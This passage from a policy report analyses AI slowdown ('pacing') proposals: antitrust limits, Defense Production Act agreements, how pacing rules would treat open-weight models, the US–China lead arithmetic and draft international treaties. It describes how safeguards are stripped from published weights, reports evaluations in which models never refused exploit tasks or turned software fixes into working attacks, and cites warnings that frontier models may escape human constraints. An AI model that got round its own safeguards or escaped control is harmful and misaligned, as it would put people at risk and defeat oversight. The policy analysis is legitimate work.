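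Encouragement from the White House would not necessarily protect the companies. In a 1940 case about oil companies propping up the price of petrol, the Supreme Court said that tacit approval by officials would have given them no immunity. The same problem could arise if AI companies used a voluntary government document to agree on a slower pace. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) describes one such document, released by the White House and leading AI companies, as a path towards self-regulation. Companies could probably follow a shared testing standard with little legal risk, but a shared limit on progress would be much riskier.

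Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Experts who replied to a lobby may not represent the whole field, but Felstead also opposes a general exemption. Federal agencies have withdrawn their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors and asked in February 2026 for comments on new ones, according to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. New guidelines could explain which safety talks the agencies consider acceptable. They would reassure companies about federal enforcement but could not stop subscribers or states from suing.

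### What section 708 allows

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which Samuel Hammond suggested as a model, offers stronger protection without a new law. It lets the president, or an official acting for the president, sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors. The sponsor must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. The attorney general, after consulting the head of the Federal Trade Commission, must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The government supervises the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it.

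Companies that take part get a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including private lawsuits, for what they do under the agreement, unless they acted in order to break antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate the production and distribution of medical equipment during the pandemic.

For AI, the simplest agreement would let companies warn one another about security flaws and share the results of dangerous-capability tests. A common waiting period between models would be harder to justify, because agencies have mostly used section 708 to increase supplies or distribute them better. Officials would have to argue that slower AI development helps national defence, and a plaintiff could challenge that argument in court.

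An agreement under section 708 would also be voluntary, so a company could refuse to join or leave when it fell behind. A voluntary agreement might be enough in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. The most immediate obstacle is that the administration would have to approve the agreement, and the president has rejected a slowdown.

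## What would pacing rules do to open-source AI?

Most pacing rules assume that a company still controls its model after training it. A regulator can tell Anthropic to delay using a new Claude model, or to withdraw it, because Anthropic and its cloud partners hold every copy. An open-weight developer gives up this control when it publishes the weights. Pacing rules would therefore affect open-weight models in much the same way whether or not the developer also publishes the code and data information that would make them open source in the strict sense.

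The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers cannot recall published weights, because people copy them and pass them on. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. If it was trained to refuse harmful requests, they can retrain it to comply, or find and suppress the internal activity that accompanies refusals. They can then run the model on private computers, where nobody monitors how they use it.

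Once thousands of people have copies of an open model, a regulator has no single operator to tell to wait. Some of these models run on consumer hardware, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in 2025 that models that small match the frontier within about a year.

### What would each rule demand?

**Testing before release** matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can stop an open model after its release. The test also has to be harder, because evaluators can test a closed model with its safeguards on but have to assume that someone will remove an open model's safeguards. For this reason, before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. A small developer might need the government to pay for such a test.

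The Chinese company Z.ai has shown that an open developer can at least delay a release for safety work. In August it postponed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to do this work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released them three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights, so someone who runs a private copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

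A draft statute by Dean Ball treats anyone who fine-tunes another developer's model, or otherwise substantially modifies its weights, as the developer of the result. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples. The rule makes sense for a company that teaches a model virology, but a dental clinic that fine-tunes one to book appointments shouldn't need a bioweapons test. A law could exempt the clinic by covering only modifications that use a lot of computing. But removing safeguards takes very little computing, so the law would also exempt people who do that, and theirs is the modification that matters most.

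**A speed limit** that made developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research would put open developers at a disadvantage, because their competitors could download the model and start at once. The law could avoid this by delaying publication, or by making every frontier company wait before using any much stronger model, whoever built it. The second approach seems fairer, and inspectors would have to watch only a few large companies. Most people who modify models would be unaffected, because they are not building frontier models.

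Relying on a model's licence to enforce pacing rules would probably fail. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one for intelligence work.

**A cap on computing for research** is the easiest of these rules to apply, because it takes effect before there are any weights to publish. Inspectors could check open and closed developers' chips in the same way. But the cap would probably hurt open developers more. Larsen and Dean expect companies to use most of the chips freed from research to serve customers. Open developers earn less from that, because any cloud company can host their models without having paid for the research. The cap would barely affect people who modify open models, because fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing used for the original training.

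**Liability** could be the most expensive rule for an open developer. A company that discovers a dangerous fault in a closed model can fix it the same day, whereas an open developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone switch. If 10 million people download a free model and each copy carries an expected legal cost of $1, the developer faces an expected bill of $10 million, with no revenue from those copies to cover it.

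Courts would also have to decide how far to hold a developer responsible for what others do with a modified version of its model. It would be reasonable to hold the original developer responsible for dangers that competent testing would have found, including testing with the safeguards removed, and the modifier responsible for whatever it added. The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights, which usually means legal protection for developers who meet set conditions.

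How many open developers these rules reach depends on the threshold. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that the $500 million revenue threshold in the California and New York laws protects them. That threshold can still exempt a very capable open developer. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to the same report, and will remain well below the threshold even if its revenue doubles this year, as it has every year since 2022.

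Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) prefers revenue to training cost as a threshold for regulation because, it argues, nobody can properly measure a model's cost when developers build on one another's work. That is a real difficulty, but revenue is a particularly poor guide to the danger of a model that its developer gives away.

### What have lawmakers tried?

The first serious legislative fight over these problems was in California in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut their models down and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Critics feared that the shutdown duty would make open release impossible, since developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Legislators narrowed the duty to copies under the developer's control.

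They also divided responsibility for modified models. Anyone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, and used enough computing power, would have become the developer of the new version. Otherwise, the original developer would have kept some responsibility for what others made from its model. Meta and other opponents argued that this would discourage companies from publishing weights. Supporters replied that the bill's $100 million cost threshold would spare nearly all open developers.

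Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, not that it threatened openness. Its successor, SB 53, has no shutdown requirement.

The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, explicitly exempts open models from some of its requirements. A developer qualifies if it publishes the model's weights, along with information about its architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. Qualifying developers don't have to prepare the technical documents that others must supply to regulators and to businesses that build on their models. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

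The Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover those that pose "systemic risk", which are the models pacing rules would target. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model, open or closed, must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

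Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵, which hardly any fine-tuning approaches. This exempts the dental clinic, but also someone who uses a little computing to remove a model's safeguards.

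### The July letter

The debate over open models intensified just before the debate over pacing did. In mid-July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights within days. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models.

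Two days later, Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter in defence of open weights. It started with 25 companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026), and Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that Microsoft counted more than 270 organisations by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI's support for this letter is consistent with its support for the pacing letter, because the open-weights signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and the pacing signatories asked only for tools. Its signature is still surprising after its warnings in Washington.

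Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training their own, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It admits that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety because many outsiders can find a model's faults and develop safeguards. It adds that closed models can also fail or suffer breaches, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

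Their main precedent is open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. The comparison only partly works, because a programmer can read open-source code, find a bug and fix it, but nobody can read billions of numerical weights in the same way. Researchers still learn things from weights that they could not learn through a company's chat service, and AISI uses open models for some of its safety research.

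Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that open models are "important to America's freedom to innovate" and help researchers improve AI's safety and security (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also told the committee that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply. Nvidia has a financial interest in open models, since every additional model creates demand for its chips. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business model helps predict its position, and cheap open models threaten the profits of companies that sell access to closed ones.

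### Anthropic's reply

Amodei answered on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect his company from competition, he wrote, but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for three things instead:

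- tighter controls on the sale and smuggling of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- action against companies that copy stronger models through industrial-scale distillation
- mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed

The first two would slow Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights. The third would affect open developers most directly. Amodei says that testing, rather than a decision made in advance, should determine whether open models are riskier. But if the tests allow for the removal of safeguards, an open model would probably do worse than a closed model with the same dangerous ability, because only the closed developer can keep its safeguards in place.

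He also disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. The signatories' argument is mostly about cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours, so both sides could be right about their own examples.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers. The firm would base regulation on a model's capabilities and risks rather than on openness alone.

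### How far behind are open models?

Evaluators usually measure the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases. AISI did this with 70 short cybersecurity tasks and with simulated attacks on company networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

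| Evaluator | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because some tests are public and developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The comparisons also leave out the closed companies' best unreleased models, so open models are further behind the frontier than the table shows.

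A lag of several months can still mean a big difference in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, whereas the best models did so 20 times on average. But Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. Among the models the institutes had tested, only closed ones had done that before.

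### What is known about misuse?

The best-documented misuse of open models involves images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month and judged almost 3,000 of them to be criminal child abuse material. Offenders were running open image generators on their own computers, where no company could filter the output. Pacing would not have prevented this misuse, because those generators were far from the frontier of general-purpose AI.

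Evidence about powerful open language models comes mostly from tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks in which an AI agent tried to exploit a software flaw. It also complied with sensitive biological requests more often than the American models CAISI tested. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* reported that Brockman, of OpenAI, expected the model to speed up cyber threats considerably. The Firefox result gives his warning some support.

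The small number of confirmed attacks using open models is only weak evidence that these models are safe, because nobody monitors private copies. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had closed the group's accounts. If the group had used an open model, the victims might have noticed the attack without learning which model was involved.

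Open models also help defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs because the material looked dangerous, so Hugging Face ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

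The episode does show that a closed model's safeguards can fail the people they should protect. But closed companies could also fix this by approving trusted defenders in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most cyber-capable models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such schemes would suit a company like Hugging Face better than a lone volunteer who maintains free software.

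### Marginal risk

People who defend open models often ask about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst names a specific threat, then estimates how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence of added danger, asks how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was not good enough to do this for most kinds of misuse.

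Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year, and 130 in the year after an open model appears. If closed models would have enabled 20 of the 30 extra attacks anyway, the open model's marginal risk is 10 attacks, or fewer if it also helps defenders prevent some.

This is a better way to judge a release than listing everything bad a model could do, but if each developer compares its model only with the last open release, every release can look harmless. Ten releases that each raise the danger by 5% raise it by 63% together. A regulator could avoid this by comparing new models with those available on a fixed date.

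Marginal risk also depends on what foreign developers have published. Once a Chinese company has released a model that can write software exploits, releasing an equally capable American one adds little danger, and the American model might have better safeguards. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open models a national priority because most of the capable ones are Chinese. The argument is much weaker for the first downloadable model of its kind.

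### Would pacing destroy open development?

Pacing rules that covered only the frontier would leave most open development alone. Researchers could still publish small models, and businesses could still adapt them. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that even a complete halt to frontier development would not require a ban on open weights, because current open models are not capable enough to start improving themselves and their users lack the computing power. The writer works for a company that serves open models, but the point about computing is sound.

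The main danger to open developers comes from Amodei's capability thresholds, which require matching safeguards. Suppose a closed company passes such a threshold in January and satisfies the regulator with monitoring and account checks. Six months later an open developer reaches the same level, but it can't promise either safeguard once it has published the weights. It could still sell access through its own service, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 before publishing, but it couldn't release the weights of a model at that level.

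Pacing could put a ceiling on the capabilities of open models, and given the current lag, they could reach it within a year of closed models. Better techniques might raise the ceiling. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which could let developers confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model and leave that part out of the published weights. The regulator could also lift the restriction once defences had improved enough, for example after software companies had fixed the flaws a model could find.

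### Would pacing help open models catch up?

If a law slowed only the leading companies, open developers could in theory overtake them. How quickly depends on how much open developers learn from closed ones. Suppose both gain 12 points a year on some index of capability and open models are 6 points behind. A law then halves the leaders' speed to 6 points a year:

| Share of open progress that depends on the frontier | Open models' yearly gain | Time to catch up |
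|---|---|---|
| None | 12 points | 1 year |
| Half | 9 points | 2 years |
| All | 6 points | Never |

In the last case, the gap stays at 6 points, but the lag doubles from six months to a year because everyone moves more slowly.

Nobody knows the true share, but it is probably well above zero. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, and The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. The July letter defends distillation in general as a widely used technique but accepts action against unlawful copying. If Congress slowed the leaders, cracked down on distillation and tightened chip controls at the same time, as Amodei wants, Chinese open developers would lose much of the advantage that pacing gave them.

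A shorter lag between closed and open models would have both benefits and risks. More competition would lower prices and give customers more control, which is why the Open Source Initiative supports calls for more American open models. But AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If the lag fell from six months to two, defenders would lose four months of that time. A regulator could protect some of it by delaying only the publication of weights with dangerous new abilities, as Z.ai did voluntarily.

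### Could open weights slow the frontier?

Jake Gold, a software engineer, wants to slow AI development by requiring openness. Under the law he wants Amodei to support, companies would have to publish the weights of every public model on the day of its release. It would have required Anthropic to publish Fable's weights and OpenAI to publish Astra's. He argues that the leading companies will help write any conventional pacing law, since few others understand the technical details, and that its rules will only get more complicated. He thinks companies couldn't game or dodge his rule.

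The law would slow companies down by making frontier models less profitable. If a company spends $2 billion on a model and expects to earn $5 billion from selling access, after running costs, the investment is easy to justify. If other companies can host the same model from the first day, competition might cut those earnings to $1 billion. The company would then lose $1 billion by training the model, and investors would be less willing to pay for the next one. Customers would probably get cheaper AI in the meantime.

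But Gold exempts internal and research models, and automated AI research takes place inside the companies. A company could dodge the law by keeping its best model private, using it to build a better one, and publishing only weaker versions. It might also sell the model's discoveries instead of access to the model, or deal only with selected businesses and argue that they aren't "the public".

The law would also eliminate the time defenders have to prepare for any model that companies did release, because criminals and foreign governments would get the weights at the same moment. Chinese companies could build directly on the best American models instead of distilling them. Gold's law might well reduce spending on frontier AI, but it would do so by giving everyone the most capable public models and companies a strong reason to hide their better ones.

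## Could an international agreement work while open models spread?

Adam Thierer and the economist Christian Catalini both object that if US companies slow down, China has no reason to wait for them. This objection would apply even to a perfectly written American law. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Leavy (2026) has a blunter title, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

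Amodei shares the worry. He thinks Chinese companies would take the alignment risks that American ones are trying to avoid. Even if they got away with it, he expects that they could help China dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. He therefore argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, a passage quoted and criticised by Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*

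### How long would a lead last?

Suppose the leader is *L* months of progress ahead, where a month of progress is what the follower achieves in a month. If the leader slows to a fraction *f* of the follower's speed, the gap shrinks by 1 − *f* months every month. The follower catches up after *L*/(1 − *f*) months:

| Leader's speed, compared with the follower's | Four-month lead lasts | Eight-month lead lasts |
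|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 4 months | 8 months |
| Half | 8 months | 16 months |
| Three-quarters | 16 months | 32 months |
| Nine-tenths | 40 months | 80 months |

A smaller slowdown makes the lead last longer, but the total delay is the same. With an 8-month lead, a leader at half speed makes 8 months of progress in 16 months, so it ends up 8 months behind where it would have been. At three-quarters speed, it makes 24 months of progress in 32 months and again loses 8. If both sides would otherwise move at the same speed, a leader with an *L*-month lead can lose exactly *L* months before the follower catches up, which is Amodei's rule.

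The best Chinese open models are roughly four to eight months behind public American ones, which gives an estimate of *L*. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April that China's top models lag by "several months or more". These estimates cover only public models. They also assume that American companies can protect their weights, since a thief who copied the best model could erase most of the lead in a day.

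A lead of this size would cover a 90-day wait, but not the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks even an extra year or two would be too short, and that a long enough slowdown would probably require international coordination. Thierer and Catalini's objection is therefore much stronger against a long American slowdown than against a short one.

### Would China keep its speed?

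The calculation assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's. But Tarun Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, said in Senate testimony that Chinese labs "large and small" use distillation. If the leader's models improve more slowly, the follower has less to copy.

Suppose a share *s* of the follower's progress comes from copying and slows along with the leader. The follower then needs *L*/((1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)) months to catch up. If the lead is eight months, the leader moves at half speed and half of the follower's progress is copied, catching up takes 32 months instead of 16. By then the leader will have fallen 16 months behind its original schedule. The follower would probably not slow down at once, because it could go on copying models the leader had already released. The effect would grow as it ran out of better models to copy, because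 copying alone can bring a company level with the leader but not past it.

Chips also limit Chinese companies. Chhabra thinks China meaningfully lags only on computing power, and Chan blames the shortage on both US export controls and limited capital. If controls held the follower to 80% of its former speed while the leader slowed to 50%, the gap would shrink by 0.3 months every month, and an eight-month lead would last almost 27 months. For this reason, Amodei wants to tighten controls while slowing down at home. Anthropic says democracies mainly need to avoid squandering their advantage in computing. The company would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, but Chan's testimony supports the basic claim.

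American companies may also have sped up recently, which would give them more room to slow down. METR tentatively estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. If Chinese companies have not sped up, American ones could halve their new pace and keep their whole lead. But Chinese companies use AI in their research too, so they may have sped up as well.

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he questions how much a small lead matters. A country needs minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines to turn a better model into an air force of drones. He wants people who warn of a Chinese lead to name the ability they fear and say whether it would work outside a benchmark and defeat the other side's defences. By that test, falling a month behind in general capability would matter much less than falling behind in cyberattack,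 where a model can do harm without a factory.

He also cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought US companies were close to human-level AI. A large American lead could therefore provide time for safety work but also provoke a conflict.

### Why publication matters

Arms-control treaties have usually covered weapons that can't be downloaded, but AI models can be. A country could comply fully with an agreement on how AI models are trained, and one of its companies could still release the resulting models for anyone in the world to use. The strongest open models are Chinese, so in practice the question is mostly what Chinese companies are allowed to release.

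Suppose an agreement lets its members train models with up to 10²⁶ computing operations, and a country outside the agreement can perform only 10²⁵. If a member publishes a model trained at the limit, the outsider can download it and use its own 10²⁵ operations to train it further. The resulting model will have been trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 11 times what the outsider could perform alone and slightly more than the agreement allows its members. A criminal group would need only to remove the model's safeguards and run it, without training anything.

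A limit on publishing weights would close this gap, and other governments would notice a violation quickly because anyone can see published weights. Enforcement would be much harder, because sanctions cannot undo a release. One careless company, thief or angry employee could do permanent damage, so the agreement would also have to require good security for unpublished weights.

Such a limit would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell access to closed models and could continue to do so. Moonshot and Z.ai would lose part of what attracts foreign users, and people in poorer countries would lose free models. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, has pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. A Chinese negotiator could make the same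 complaint about a publication rule, and it would have some merit.

Negotiators could make the rule fairer by delaying releases instead of banning them, and by promising other countries cheap access to hosted models in the meantime. They could also set the training limit low enough that nobody may train a dangerous model, so that companies can safely publish whatever they are still allowed to make. A higher limit would require a stricter publication rule.

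### Amodei's plan

Talks with China are the third step of Amodei's September plan. In the meantime, he would keep restricting China's access to chips. Stan reports that Amodei also asked Washington to act against China's use of data centres abroad.

In November Amodei described this as pursuing coordination "while also holding the line on export controls", and praised the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China. The three bills he supports are MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, according to Mowshowitz, who also favours them. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The requirement is meant to catch smugglers, but inspectors could use the same technology to check compliance with an international agreement.

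The plan's first two steps have the advantage of not depending on China, but the plan offers the Chinese government little in return for cooperating. Lifting export controls would be a valuable concession in a negotiation, but a government that has promised to keep them cannot offer it. China's only gain would be a lower risk of disaster, so the plan works best if Chinese leaders come to fear AI about as much as Amodei does.

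### Plan A

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to act first and then negotiate. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious. The US government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, such as the group's own Plan A or the MIRI draft described below, which the group calls Plan S. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the fallback would be Plan B, in which American companies resume development as slowly as they can without losing and the government looks for ways to slow China down.

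A pause is a more convincing signal than an essay, because a country that only wanted to win would not give up months of its lead. But the lead would shrink while diplomats talked. If the leading country started eight months ahead and stopped AI development completely, diplomats would have eight months to reach a deal before the follower caught up. If they gave up after four months, the leader could continue at half speed for only another eight months before losing its lead. The Soviet Union and the United States began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and signed a treaty in 1987.

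The group prefers to pace domestic AI development by capping the computing used for AI research. Governments could apply the same cap in an international deal and inspect each other's chip logs. The cap would slow the arrival of new open models but would not restrict their publication, so negotiators would need a separate rule for any model that was dangerous to release.

### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. Its researchers drafted a treaty to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with two limits on training:

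- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Anyone who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval, and inspectors monitor the training.

The upper limit is a hundredth of the level at which California's SB 53 applies, and a fifth of what OpenAI used to train its open model gpt-oss-120B. The draft would let people keep using existing models, but it bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same computing power. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then in two years a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would be as capable as one that needs nine times as many today.

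Verification would depend on chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few companies. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence agencies, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track every new one. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their hardware in a monitored facility. Inspectors would be on site at first. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

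The 16-chip allowance shows how published weights complicate even a strict treaty. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take two years to reach the upper limit, so inspectors would have time to notice. But the same chips could do 10²¹ operations of fine-tuning in less than a day, and they have enough memory to run a model with a trillion parameters. An unmonitored group could therefore alter and use large open models released before the treaty, although it could not easily build a better one.

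Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up America's lead, forgo useful AI and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. In November 2025, they thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that the political will did not exist. A year of progress has probably made their limits less protective, because developers can now do more with 10²⁴ operations and many more capable models are available to download.

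| | Amodei | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The rate of unchecked progress in democracies, then in China if talks succeed | The speed of AI development in both countries | Large training runs, dangerous research and unmonitored chips |
| How to verify it | Embedded evaluators at home, with the method for China still to be agreed | Audited chip logs, if it uses the group's computing cap | Chip tracking, inspectors and intelligence agencies |
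| Publishing weights | Allowed for models that pass safety tests | Needs its own rule, because a computing cap does not cover it | Nobody could legally train a new model above the limit, so there would be none to publish |
| Publishing research | None of his five principles restricts it | Needs its own rule | The ban on dangerous research would leave no new results to publish |

### What China has said and done

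Chinese officials rejected Amodei's proposal within two days. On 14 September, the state-run Global Times reported that the commerce ministry had called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan observed that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. The foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

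The complaints were mostly about the export controls that came with the slowdown. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei accepts the need to work with China while openly trying to widen America's lead. Two days later, Chinese experts quoted by Qi said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate are trying to contain China, and called for more coordination between the major economies. Leicht and Singer think the government's response reflects this rivalry more than a permanent position and may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

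The United States and China were talking about AI while their officials traded accusations. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). But within days Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

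China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

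These rules are nearly the opposite of what an agreement to contain dangerous models would need. They are strictest about private deployments, which a company can still shut down, and most lenient about published models, which nobody can recall. But even a simple licence for open-source exports could give Chinese officials a way to delay a release, and the ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims.

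China's official language on AI changed in November. On November 3, the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

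Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

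Neither September's insults nor November's warnings should be given too much weight. The Qiushi essay is good evidence that party officials may now discuss human extinction as a serious risk, but weak evidence that they would accept foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. Neither government has publicly offered to slow anything down.

### The Paris Call and the United Nations

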